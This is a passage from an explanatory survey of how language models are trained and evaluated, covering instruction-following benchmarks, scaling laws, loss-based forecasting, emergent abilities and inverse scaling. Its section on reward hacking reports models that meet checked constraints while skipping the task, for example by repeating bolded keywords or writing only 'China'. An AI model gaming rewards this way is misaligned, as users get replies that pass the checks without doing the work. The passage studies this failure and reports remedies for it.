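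The gain on IFBench probably overstates how far the skill carried over, because IFTrain and IFBench overlap. Both include instructions to place a given keyword at a particular position in a particular sentence, to produce palindromes, and to copy passages.

Scores have risen a great deal since then. In November 2026, Grok 4.3 led Artificial Analysis' public ranking, *IFBench Benchmark*, with 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 with 82.9%. But IFBench's constraints have been public since 2025, and developers can train on similar ones, so a high score is now weaker evidence that a model can follow new constraints than it was when the benchmark appeared.

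### When the model neglects the task

The program that scores the replies does not check whether they do the task. One model trained this way received a word problem about a flower shop's profits, with instructions to include "interview" at least five times and four other keywords. It repeated the keywords in bold instead of solving the problem. This is *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. On AlpacaEval 2, which compares the general quality of answers, Tülu's score fell from 33.5 to 21.3.

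To address this, Pyatkin and colleagues added a reward model trained on human preferences. Replies that met a constraint received a bonus if this model rated them highly and a penalty if it did not. The AlpacaEval score recovered to 31.6, but the IFBench score fell back to 30, losing most of its earlier improvement.

Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, found a similar pattern in leading models. They had three strong models rate, from 1 to 10, how well each IFBench reply answered the request. Models that met more constraints tended to give poorer answers. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 9.33 on one request for an explanation. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, it replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and scored 2.00. The checking program still gave that reply full marks. Some loss of quality is unavoidable with odd constraints,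 but an explanation can easily contain five numbers.

Yoon and colleagues used Bayes' rule to show what the automatic reward leaves out:

p(reply | request, constraints) ∝ p(constraints | reply, request) × p(reply | request)

The reward is a proxy for the first factor on the right, whether the reply meets the constraints. It ignores the second, how likely the reply would be as an answer to the request alone. Rewarding that probability directly also failed, because repetitive text is easy to predict and so earns a high reward. Under this reward, the replies of a small Qwen3 model grew from 485 tokens to 1,677 on average, and their quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

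Their method, CALIF, instead keeps the probability within a range:

1. Before training, the original model answers each prompt once with the constraints and once without.
2. The program computes the average log-probability per token of both replies, given only the request. The reply with constraints sets the lower limit and the reply without them sets the upper limit.
3. During training, a new reply that meets at least one constraint earns a small bonus if its own average lies between the limits. Below the range it earns only the ordinary reward, and above the range it earns nothing.

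Across five model settings with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, training on constraints alone raised the average IFBench score from 27.0 to 44.9 but lowered answer quality from 4.51 to 2.96. CALIF gained less than half as much on IFBench, reaching 34.6, with a quality of 4.59. Its gains carried over better to three other benchmarks, which also score the content of an answer. In Yoon and colleagues' 45 comparisons with the original models on these benchmarks, CALIF improved 40 results, while training on constraints alone improved 14.

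### Scoring the task as well

*LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, October 2026) takes a different approach and makes the task part of the score. In its benchmark, LIFT-Bench, a model drafts a document on a given topic. Most tasks include an outline, with separate constraints for each section. In a document about the ice hockey world championships, for example, the section on history must be in German, contain "tournament" at least three times and describe the event's origins. A program checks the language and counts the uses of "tournament". Another model, Gemma 4 31B, reads only that section and judges whether it covers the required content.

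Following the outline earns 10% of the score, and the other constraints share the remaining 90%. Goldstein and colleagues write that a reply without meaningful content would score close to zero. Their weights don't quite guarantee this, because the 90% also covers language, keywords and emoji, which such a reply could still get right. The judge is also lenient, having accepted 45 of 78 passages that human annotators had rejected.

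The table gives average scores, from 0 to 1, for short documents with the fewest and the most constraints per section, and for "flat" tasks, which have no outline and apply every constraint to the whole document:

| Model | Fewest | Most | Flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.71 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
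| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.71 |

Leading models did very well when each constraint applied to one section. They did worse on flat tasks, where every constraint covers the same text, although these tasks contain far fewer constraints in total. The small GPT-5 nano matched GPT-5.5 on flat tasks. The reason for these results is unclear. Goldstein and colleagues did not check each task for contradictions, which may be more of a problem in flat tasks.

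They also trained Qwen2.5-7B on IFTrain and, separately, on LIFT-Train, a set of training tasks made the same way as the benchmark. With IFTrain, the median reply shrank from 114 words to 18. One task was to write a chapter of alternative history about China's 1911 revolution without using any word more than four times. The model wrote only "China" and received the full reward. With LIFT-Train, the median reply stayed above 380 words.

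| Benchmark | Before | After IFTrain | After LIFT-Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFBench | 27.0 | 43.0 | 27.8 |
| LIFT-Bench | 42.3 | 45.1 | 82.2 |
| AdvancedIF | 39.2 | 37.4 | 40.1 |
| ComplexBench | 32.4 | 31.6 | 32.7 |

AdvancedIF and ComplexBench are independent tests with several requirements per prompt. LIFT-Train prevented the collapse into short answers, but nearly all of its benefit was limited to its own kind of task. Scoring the content evidently protects the main task but doesn't produce a general ability to follow constraints.

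### Does long reasoning get in the way?

Several studies found that reasoning can make models worse at following constraints. *When Thinking Fails* (2025) tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that accuracy often dropped substantially when the prompt included an instruction to reason step by step. Ren, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Trade-off*, compared two 7-billion-parameter models. The one trained on solutions from the reasoning model R1 scored 51.2 on a mathematics contest and 61.7 on IFEval, while an ordinary instruction-tuned model scored 7.2 and 73.9.

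Those two models differ in more than their reasoning. When Ren and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned model itself to reason, and included some instruction-following examples, its IFEval score fell only to 72.3. Its score fell more on FollowBench, from 55.1 to 49.4. That benchmark adds constraints one at a time, up to a total of five.

Other results suggest, by contrast, that reasoning can help models follow instructions. In Yoon and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-4B met every requirement in 30.9% of AdvancedIF prompts without reasoning and in 41.1% with it. Pyatkin and colleagues used their automatic rewards to train the base Qwen2.5-7B model, with a prompt format that made it reason first, and it scored 53.7 on IFBench. The instruction-tuned version scored 45.9 with the same rewards. The harm seems to come from training that rewards correct solutions and gives little weight to constraints,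 rather than from reasoning itself.

Ren and colleagues' remedy fits this explanation. They wrote prompts with one to five constraints and collected the model's replies. They treated a reply written after they added a constraint as an example of meeting it, and the earlier reply as an example of missing it. They then trained a reward model on these pairs to score constraints that a program can't check, such as imitating an author's style. Reinforcement learning with these scores, automatic checks, and mathematics and science problems raised the R1-trained model from 61.7 to 71.7 on IFEval. Its average on six tests of reasoning and knowledge stayed at 52.0. *When Thinking Fails* proposes a remedy that needs less compute, a classifier that decides for each prompt whether the model should reason at all.

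Instructions about the reasoning itself, such as which language to reason in, are harder to enforce. In *ReasonIF* (2025), open models followed them in fewer than 25% of their reasoning texts, and compliance fell further on harder problems. *ReasonIF* tested two remedies, one of which was fine-tuning on artificial examples.

### Many instructions at once

Larger models generally cope better with several instructions. The cleanest comparison is within one model family. Yoon and colleagues found that Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters met every requirement in 18.1% of AdvancedIF prompts, while the 4-billion-parameter version did so in 30.9%, both without reasoning. In LIFT-Bench, the small model GPT-5 nano lost 24 points between the fewest and the most constraints, while GPT-5.5 lost 4. Each step up in the number of constraints elsewhere in a document lowered GPT-5 nano's score on an unchanged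 section by 5.5%, compared with 1.5% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI has not published the sizes of these two models, and they also differ in age and training.

Kutomanov describes a 2025 test called IFScale, in which models had to include up to 500 given words in a business report. The best of 20 models included 68% of them. The reasoning models o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were almost flawless up to a certain number of words and then declined quickly, while GPT-4o declined from early on.

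Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, between 10 and 160 rules at once. By 80 rules, none of them produced a single reply that followed every rule. Even a low error rate per rule can cause this. If a model follows each rule with probability p, independently of the others, it follows all N with probability pᴺ. At 95% per rule, the chance of following every rule is about 60% for 10 rules and less than 2% for 80.

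Instructions can also conflict with each other. Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, found that such conflict is an important reason why performance falls as the number of instructions grows. Real prompts for AI agents often contain many instructions that could conflict. Those in *AGENTIF* (2025) average 1,723 words and about 12 constraints, and even the best model tested followed every instruction in fewer than 30% of the prompts. *AGENTIF* recommends splitting such a prompt into several shorter ones.

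## What do scaling laws predict, and for which text?

Larger models did better in most of the comparisons so far, but each comparison covered only a few sizes, and the models often differed in other ways too. A *scaling law* is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that links a model's loss to its number of parameters, the amount of training text and the training compute. Developers use it to estimate an expensive model's loss before paying to train it. The estimate holds for text from the same collection as the training data, but it doesn't establish whether loss also falls on other kinds of text, which matters more for generalisation.

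### How researchers fit a scaling law

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. *Train many small models.* They differ in their number of parameters, N, and in the number of training tokens, D.
2. *Measure the loss.* Each model predicts text from the same collection that it did not see in training.
3. *Plot and fit.* Researchers plot loss against N, D or compute, with both axes on logarithmic scales. A *power law*, in which the loss is proportional to N^−α, then appears as a straight line, and a larger α makes it steeper.
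4. *Extrapolate.* They extend the line to sizes that nobody has trained yet.

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, because each token takes about two operations per parameter to make the prediction and four to work out how to change the weights.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, made the method well known. They trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of WebText2, a collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. For models with plenty of training text, the loss followed

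L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

Doubling the number of parameters therefore lowers the loss by only about 5%, and *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) notes that halving the loss takes about 10,000 times as many parameters. The law was influential because it held over such a wide range that researchers could use small models to forecast the loss of large ones. The shape of the network had little effect. When Kaplan and colleagues varied the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40, the loss changed by a few per cent.

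This formula cannot hold forever, because it lets the loss fall towards zero, and Kaplan and colleagues pointed out that no predictor can always know the next word. They calculated that their laws would contradict each other at a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten. They also had no theory to explain the laws, which made it hard to tell where the laws could be trusted.

### Bigger models or more text?

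A developer with a fixed compute budget can train a large model on little text or a smaller one on more. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grew in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.73. By this rule, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. The rule influenced the size of GPT-3, which was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter.

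Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind reached a different answer in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), after training more than 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters. In one of their three methods, they fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of several sizes on each. A larger model has more capacity but can be trained on less text with the same compute, so an intermediate size did best at each budget. The best size grew as compute to the power 0.49, and the other two methods gave 0.50 and 0.46. On this evidence, a developer with ten times the compute should use about three times as many parameters and three times as much text.

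DeepMind tested the advice with the same compute budget it had used for Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. That budget was almost 200 times the largest of the nine budgets. The new model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It had a lower loss than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a varied collection of text, and scored 67.6% on the MMLU knowledge test, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. The two models also differed slightly in tokenizer and training algorithm, but those differences are unlikely to explain such a broad improvement.

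Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the disagreement partly on Kaplan's *learning rate*, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Kaplan's team had lowered it on one fixed schedule, however long a model trained. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, checked this by recreating Kaplan's set-up and correcting it piece by piece. They started with an exponent of 0.84 on one of their two datasets:

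- Counting the compute of the last layer, which turns the network's output into probabilities over the vocabulary, reduced the exponent to 0.71.
- Shortening the initial period in which the learning rate rises, which was too long for small models, reduced it to 0.60.
- Choosing the learning rate and other training settings separately for each model size brought it to 0.50.

Matching the schedule to the length of training made little difference. Pearce and Song (2024) also rejected Hoffmann's explanation in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*. They assumed Chinchilla's law was correct, simulated models as small as Kaplan's, and left out the parameters that store the vocabulary, as Kaplan had. The simulated exponent was 0.74 to 0.78. The two studies differ on how much this omission matters, but both trace much of the error to small models, in which the vocabulary takes up a large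 share of the parameters and compute.

Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and that ratio became a rule of thumb. It minimises the loss for a given training budget but does not account for the cost of running the model afterwards. Small models are cheaper to run, so developers often train them on far more text than the rule suggests, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains.

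### A worked example

In their third method, Hoffmann and colleagues fitted one formula to all their runs:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the predicted loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the *irreducible loss*, which would remain even with a model of unlimited size and unlimited training text, because language is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the loss due to the model's limited size, and B/D^β the loss due to limited training text. A and B set how large these two terms are, and α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

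For Chinchilla, N is 7 × 10¹⁰, and N^0.34 is about 4,868, so the size term is 406.4 / 4,868 = 0.0835. D is 1.4 × 10¹², and D^0.28 is about 2,517, so the data term is 410.7 / 2,517 = 0.1632. The predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.0835 + 0.1632, or about 1.937. The table shows the same calculation for other sizes, and its last column uses corrected constants, explained below.

| Parameters | Tokens | Size term | Data term | Loss | Loss, corrected |
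|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 280 billion (Gopher) | 300 billion | 0.0521 | 0.2512 | 1.993 | 2.000 |
| 70 billion (Chinchilla) | 1.4 trillion | 0.0835 | 0.1632 | 1.937 | 1.974 |
| 700 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.0382 | 0.1632 | 1.891 | 1.929 |
| 7 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 0.0174 | 0.1632 | 1.871 | 1.909 |
| 70 billion | 14 trillion | 0.0835 | 0.0856 | 1.859 | 1.931 |

Giving Chinchilla ten times the parameters would lower its loss by 0.045, or 2.3%, and another tenfold increase would lower it by only 0.021. With 1.4 trillion training tokens, no model could get below a loss of 1.853, which is the irreducible loss of 1.69 plus 0.163 from limited data. Because most of Chinchilla's loss is irreducible, even a perfect model would have a perplexity of about 5.4, compared with Chinchilla's 6.9.

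The loss is an average of logarithms, one per token, so a drop of only 0.045 adds up to 45 over a text of 1,000 tokens. The larger model therefore gives the whole text a probability more than 10¹⁹ times higher than the smaller model does.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found errors in the constants published in Hoffmann's paper. They recovered 240 data points from one of the paper's plots and refitted the formula. Hoffmann's fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 had added to the error. The corrected values are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366.

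The correction hardly changes the benefit of a larger model, but it cuts the benefit of ten times more text from 0.078 to 0.043. As a result, the corrected formula implies about 20 tokens per parameter, which matches the ratio used to train Chinchilla and supported by the original paper's other two methods. The published formula implied about 70.

The correction also shows how uncertain the irreducible loss, E, is. According to the published constants, more parameters and text could still reduce Chinchilla's loss by 0.247, but according to the corrected ones, by only 0.157. The corrected constants fit the recovered data much better, but their estimate of E still has a standard error of 0.03. It is also unclear which formula is best. *Skaling* (2026) combines features of Kaplan's and Hoffmann's formulas. On one set of training runs, the combined formula reduced the error in extrapolating to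 larger models by about two thirds, but it was barely better than Hoffmann's for the most distant predictions.

All these constants are specific to the kind of data they were fitted to. *Scaling an Autoregressive Transformer for Single-Cell Generation* (2026) found that the same formula held for models trained on measurements from about 200 million biological cells, but the constants had to be measured again. They were E = 2.90, α = 0.81 and β = 0.57, and the best model size grew as compute to the power 0.41.

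### Does the loss on other text fall too?

Kaplan and colleagues tested their models on text from outside WebText2: two collections of books, English Wikipedia, and Common Crawl (a broad sample of the web). The losses were higher on these texts than on WebText2, but they fell by about the same amount as models grew. For example, if a larger model lowered the loss on WebText2 from 3.0 to 2.5, its loss on another collection might fall from 3.2 to 2.7.

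The loss on WebText2 almost completely determined the loss on the other texts. A large model partway through training did about as well on them as a smaller, fully trained model with the same WebText2 loss. The number of layers did not affect this relationship.

This is good evidence that the models learned more than the peculiarities of their training collection. If they had learned only those peculiarities, the gap would have widened much more as they improved, but it grew only very slowly. In the terms used earlier, the models generalised to a new field, with next-token prediction as the task.

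It is also a limited kind of generalisation. A constant gap means that making a model larger does not remove its disadvantage on unfamiliar text. The four collections were mostly English prose, much like the training pages, so the result is little evidence about program code or Javanese. An average over all tokens can also hide changes in the ones that matter. If drug names make up 1% of the tokens in a set of medical notes, lowering the loss on them by one point would lower the average by only 0.01.

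Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, tested the relation on more varied text. They trained 528 models, 88 on each of six collections, which ranged from ordinary web pages to pure program code. Then they measured each model's loss on the other collections. A *shifted power law* described the results:

L_other ≈ K × (L_train − E_train)^κ + E_other

L_train is the loss on text from the training collection, and E_train is its irreducible part. E_other is the loss a model would approach on the other text with unlimited size and unlimited text from the training collection. K and κ are fitted constants. If both equal 1, the formula reduces to Kaplan's constant gap.

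The exponent κ determines whether equal reductions in training loss produce equal reductions in loss on the other text. For example, if K = 1 and κ = 2, reducing the reducible part of the training loss from 1.0 to 0.5 lowers the loss on the other text by 0.75, and reducing it from 0.5 to 0 lowers that loss by another 0.25, so the returns diminish. With κ = 0.5, the same two steps lower it by 0.29 and then 0.71.

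For many pairs of collections, κ was close to 1, as Kaplan's result would suggest. The clearest exceptions were models trained on web pages with little or no code and tested on code. Once these models were very good at English, further gains did little to improve their predictions of code. E_other was often well above the loss that training directly on the other text could reach, even for collections that looked alike, and more web text alone would never close that gap.

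Brandfonbrener and colleagues also measured the loss on the correct answers to multiple-choice questions, where the returns usually increased. They suggest that such questions resemble rare parts of the training text, which models learn late. The fitted curves extrapolated well to models trained with 20 times more compute, although results were noisier for questions than for ordinary text. When the researchers predicted a large model's loss after training on a new collection of text, the typical error was between 1% and 2% for HellaSwag, where a model picks the likely continuation of a description, and at least 10% for ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions.

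### Why the choice of training text matters most

To find out why the relation between losses varies, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, changed one part of the training set-up at a time. They compared more than 6,000 *checkpoints*, copies of models saved at different stages of training. Changing the training text substantially shifted the curve relating the losses. The tokenizer and the network's design had small effects, and model size, context length and most training settings had almost none.

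The effect is easiest to see in models of similar size. The table compares Llama, a transformer with 417 million parameters, with Mamba, a network of 421 million that works without attention. Each had seen about 8 billion tokens from one of three collections. FineWeb-Edu contains web pages selected for their educational value, C4 contains general web pages, and the version of the Pile used here leaves out copyrighted material. The numbers are losses, so lower is better:

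| Training text | Network | Five text collections | HellaSwag | MMLU | Five question sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 3.02 | 2.24 | 4.04 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.01 | 2.14 | 3.88 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 2.95 | 5.33 | 4.78 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 2.94 | 5.04 | 4.75 |
| The Pile | Llama | 3.41 | 3.26 | 4.46 | 4.68 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 3.41 | 3.23 | 4.51 | 4.70 |

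The Llama models trained on FineWeb-Edu and C4 had the same average loss on general text, 3.58, but their losses on MMLU answers were 2.24 and 5.33, respectively. Swapping Llama for Mamba never changed an MMLU loss by more than 0.3. The models trained on the Pile had the lowest loss on general text, partly because their loss on the Pile itself was low, but they did worse on the test questions overall than those trained on FineWeb-Edu. C4 was the best of the three training sets for HellaSwag and the worst for MMLU, so their ranking depends on the test.

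The gap on MMLU probably reflects more than knowledge. Models this small contain little of the knowledge the test covers, and training on many educational pages may instead raise scores by exposing a model to the format of exam questions and answers. The examples in GPT-3's prompts raised some of its scores in a similar way.

*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that models trained on the same mixture of text had similar abilities across a wide variety of tasks when their losses were equal, even when their architectures were chosen at random. On this account, the training text determines which abilities a model has at each level of loss, and the scaling law predicts how much compute it takes to reach that level. A better architecture reaches each level with less compute but doesn't change the abilities a model has there.

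A lower loss is informative when two models have learned from the same text, but much less so when their training text differs. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) points out that each collection of text has its own irreducible loss and its own rate of improvement. In practice, this means developers can improve a model on particular tasks by choosing pretraining data that matches them. They can also train the model on text from a particular field after pretraining, and this further training follows its own scaling laws.

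The evidence for the role of training text comes mainly from small models, and more exceptions may be found. Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained their own models on at most about 8 billion tokens, although they added larger public models to the comparison. A few of those public models did not fit the expected curve, possibly because they used the same weights to read tokens and to predict them. The paper also cites work in which networks that gained layers during training showed a markedly different relation between perplexity and task accuracy.

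Even when a model's loss on the answers is predictable, its score may not be. Mamba's loss on ARC-Challenge, a set of harder science questions, fell along a smooth curve while its accuracy never rose above chance. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviewed existing data on task performance and found that a straight-line trend fitted closely in only 39% of cases.

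## Does a lower loss mean better performance on a given task?

Mamba's loss on ARC-Challenge could fall while its accuracy stayed at chance because the two measure different things. Loss depends on how probable a model finds the right answer, whereas accuracy depends only on whether that answer is the most probable one. Suppose four models, each better than the last, answer the same multiple-choice question with four options:

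| Probability of the right answer | Probability of the strongest wrong answer | Loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 2.30 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0.40 | 1.20 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.92 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 1 |

The first improvement nearly halves the loss and leaves the score at zero. The second is much smaller but turns a wrong answer into a right one. On a test with many questions, answers change from wrong to right at different points, so the average score may rise smoothly. If most questions are about equally hard, the average may instead stay flat for a long time and then climb quickly.

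### Two ways to forecast a score

A *two-step forecast* predicts a large model's loss from its training compute, then predicts its score from that loss. A *direct forecast* predicts the score from compute without the middle step. Loss is the usual middle step because, as Lourie and colleagues note, models with the same loss tend to get similar scores even if they differ in size or in the amount of training text. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared direct forecasts for AI agents with two-step forecasts that used a combined benchmark score or ratings from human judges instead of loss.

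Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, built a two-step forecast from a set of 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For the first step, they adapted Hoffmann's formula to small models trained on far more than 20 tokens per parameter:

L = E + (a × M^η + b × M^−η) × C^−η

C is the training compute and M the number of tokens per parameter, while E, a, b and η are fitted constants. With compute fixed, a higher M means a smaller model, which raises the first term in the brackets, and more text, which lowers the second. The exponent on C is the same for every M, so extra compute reduces the reducible part of the loss at the same rate however a developer divides it between parameters and text. The second step turns loss into an error rate:

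Error = ε − k × e^(−γL)

Here ε is the error rate of a model with very high loss, and k and γ set how fast errors decline as loss falls. With illustrative values of ε = 0.85, k = 4 and γ = 1, a model with a loss of 3.0 gets 65% of answers wrong, one with a loss of 2.5 gets 52% wrong, and one with a loss of 2.0 gets 31% wrong. The second drop of 0.5 in loss reduces the error rate more than the first.

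Gadre and colleagues used this method to predict the average error of a 6.9-billion-parameter model over 17 tasks. Their prediction was within one percentage point, and it relied on experiments that took 20 times less compute than training the model. Predicting loss took relatively less compute. For a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens, experiments with 300 times less compute were enough.

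The choice of the 17 tasks made prediction easier. Gadre and colleagues started with 46 and kept those on which at least one model with 154 million parameters had scored 10 points or more above chance. This removed the tasks that small models cannot do at all, which are the hardest to forecast from small models. Averaging also makes prediction easier because irregularities on different tasks cancel out, and they warned that single tasks can be difficult to predict.

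### Why forecasts work in some studies and fail in others

Lourie and colleagues re-examined each of the 46 tasks. Eighteen of them (39%) had a close fit. On each of the other 28, scores either fell as the loss improved, rose and fell, varied too much to show a pattern, showed no trend, or stayed low and then rose sharply.

Small differences in set-up could change the pattern. Lourie and colleagues compared results on ten tasks that appeared in both Gadre's study and a second one, whose models had 20 million to 1 billion parameters. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores followed a clean trend in the second study but went up and down in Gadre's, which used fewer answer choices per question. On BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions about a passage, the second study showed no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses.

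The text used to measure the loss can also change the conclusion. When Lourie and colleagues measured loss on C4, models trained on C4 and on RedPajama, another large collection, followed the same curve of HellaSwag performance against loss. When they measured loss on program code, the C4 models seemed to do far better on HellaSwag than RedPajama models with the same loss. C4 contains little code, so models trained on it predict code badly, but HellaSwag does not test code. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions, measuring loss on code instead of C4 reversed which training collection looked better.

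Krajewski and colleagues (2026) defended forecasting in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, using the direct method. They kept the number of tokens per parameter fixed and found that the negative logarithm of accuracy fell as a power law in compute:

−ln(accuracy) = A × C^−α

If multiplying compute by some factor halves the left-hand side from 1.2 to 0.6, accuracy rises from 30% to 55%. Multiplying compute by the same factor again raises accuracy to 74%. The law held on several popular benchmarks for models with up to 17 billion parameters, and it extrapolated better than the two-step method. Krajewski and colleagues attributed the two-step method's weakness to errors that accumulate across the steps. In the illustration above, forecasting a loss of 2.45 instead of 2.5 would put the error rate 1.7 points too low, even if the second formula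 were exact.

These results are compatible with Lourie's. Krajewski and colleagues studied models trained in a consistent way, on benchmarks where such models make steady progress. Lourie and colleagues studied many more tasks, mostly with models of about a billion parameters or fewer, and compared models from different projects. A trend can be regular within one series of models but not hold for another series or another version of the test. A developer who has trained several sizes with the same recipe can therefore forecast the next one with some confidence, at least on tasks where the smaller ones already score above chance. Someone comparing published models from several companies has much less evidence on which to base a forecast.

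### Do abilities appear suddenly?

The least predictable tasks are those on which small models fail completely. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that it could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. One of its examples is WiC, the test of word meaning on which GPT-3 had scored at chance. Google's PaLM scored above chance at 540 billion parameters, although the earlier results might have suggested that scaling would never help.

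Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring rule causes most of these jumps. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and the rule is exact match. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability p¹⁰:

| Accuracy per token | Average wrong tokens out of ten | Complete answers correct |
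|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

The model eliminates three of its five errors between the first two rows, but its score rises by only 11 points. It eliminates fewer than two more between the second row and the last, yet gains almost 80 points. Exact-match scores can therefore jump when the underlying skill has improved gradually.

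Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3's arithmetic, one of the best-known cases. When they scored each answer by how many tokens would need to change to correct it, performance improved steadily with model size instead of jumping. Larger test sets also showed that the smaller models were sometimes right, which a short test could easily miss. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, over 92% of the apparent cases of emergence involved two scoring rules. One was exact match, and the other gave credit on multiple-choice questions only if the model rated the right option most probable.

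The argument explains many jumps, but exact match can still be the right measure. If the pump firm asks a model for a ten-character part number, an answer with nine correct characters will bring the wrong part. The jump in usefulness is real even though the underlying accuracy rises smoothly. The argument does offer a better way to forecast the jump, because a developer can extrapolate the accuracy per token and then calculate the share of answers that will be entirely correct. This calculation relies on errors being independent, which they often aren't. For example, a model that makes a mistake early in a sum will probably get later digits wrong too.

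Some jumps also remain under smoother measures. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) compared models of different sizes at many points in training. On tests such as MMLU and GSM8K, scores stayed near chance until the pretraining loss fell below a certain threshold, and then improved. The threshold remained when they used the Brier score, which reflects small changes because it measures the squared error in the predicted probabilities. Models of different sizes began to improve at about the same loss, which supports the view that loss is a better guide to performance than size. However, a trend fitted only to models with losses above the threshold would have missed the improvement below it.

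Sudden improvements on a task may also come from variation between training runs. Two runs with the same data and number of parameters start from different random weights, and one may learn a task that the other does not. Suppose 10% of runs succeed at one size and 60% at the next. A developer who trains one model at each size will probably see a failure followed by a success, although the chance of success has risen gradually. Zhao and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in small networks trained on artificial tasks. Lourie and colleagues cite that work to explain breakthroughs that remain when the metric is changed. The explanation is hard to test on the largest models because hardly anyone trains the same one many times.

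### When larger models do worse

On some tasks, scores fall as models grow, a pattern called *inverse scaling*. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie et al., 2023) describes examples collected through a public contest. In one task, the prompt tells the model to finish a famous saying with an unusual last word. Larger models more often wrote the familiar ending, apparently because they had memorised the saying better. Predicting ordinary text better lowers the loss, but here it made the models worse at following the instruction.

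The decline sometimes reverses at a larger size, producing a *U-shaped* curve. In another task from the contest, the model must judge whether someone was right to take a bet. Playing a game with a 90% chance of losing 100 dollars and a 10% chance of winning 5 is a bad decision, even if the player happens to win. But in the prompt's worked examples, every good bet won and every bad bet lost, so a model could answer them all by looking at the outcome. Larger models relied on that shortcut more, until GPT-3.5 did worse than its smaller predecessors. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed that GPT-4 reversed the trend and answered almost every question correctly.

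A forecast based on the smaller models would have gotten the direction of change wrong. GPT-4 was also trained differently from those models, so size alone may not explain the recovery.

### What score does a given amount of compute buy?

Controlled experiments can show how one training recipe scales, but not what other developers achieve with the same compute. For that, researchers use *observational estimates*, which fit a curve to the published results of models that many developers trained in different ways. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) fitted the curve to the best results at each level of pretraining compute, rather than the average ones, to estimate the score a developer could attain with good current methods. It then checked curves fitted to older models against newer ones. On most kinds of task, the curves still fit the newer models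 well, but in mathematical reasoning the attainable score for the same compute kept rising.

Training after pretraining has brought large gains in mathematics, so an old curve would be expected to fail there first. Compute has also become a less reliable guide to the leading models' ability. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on figures the company had just published. Better methods had contributed so much that Anthropic now considers loss a much better measure of a model's ability than total compute.

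### Is perplexity a good yardstick of capability?

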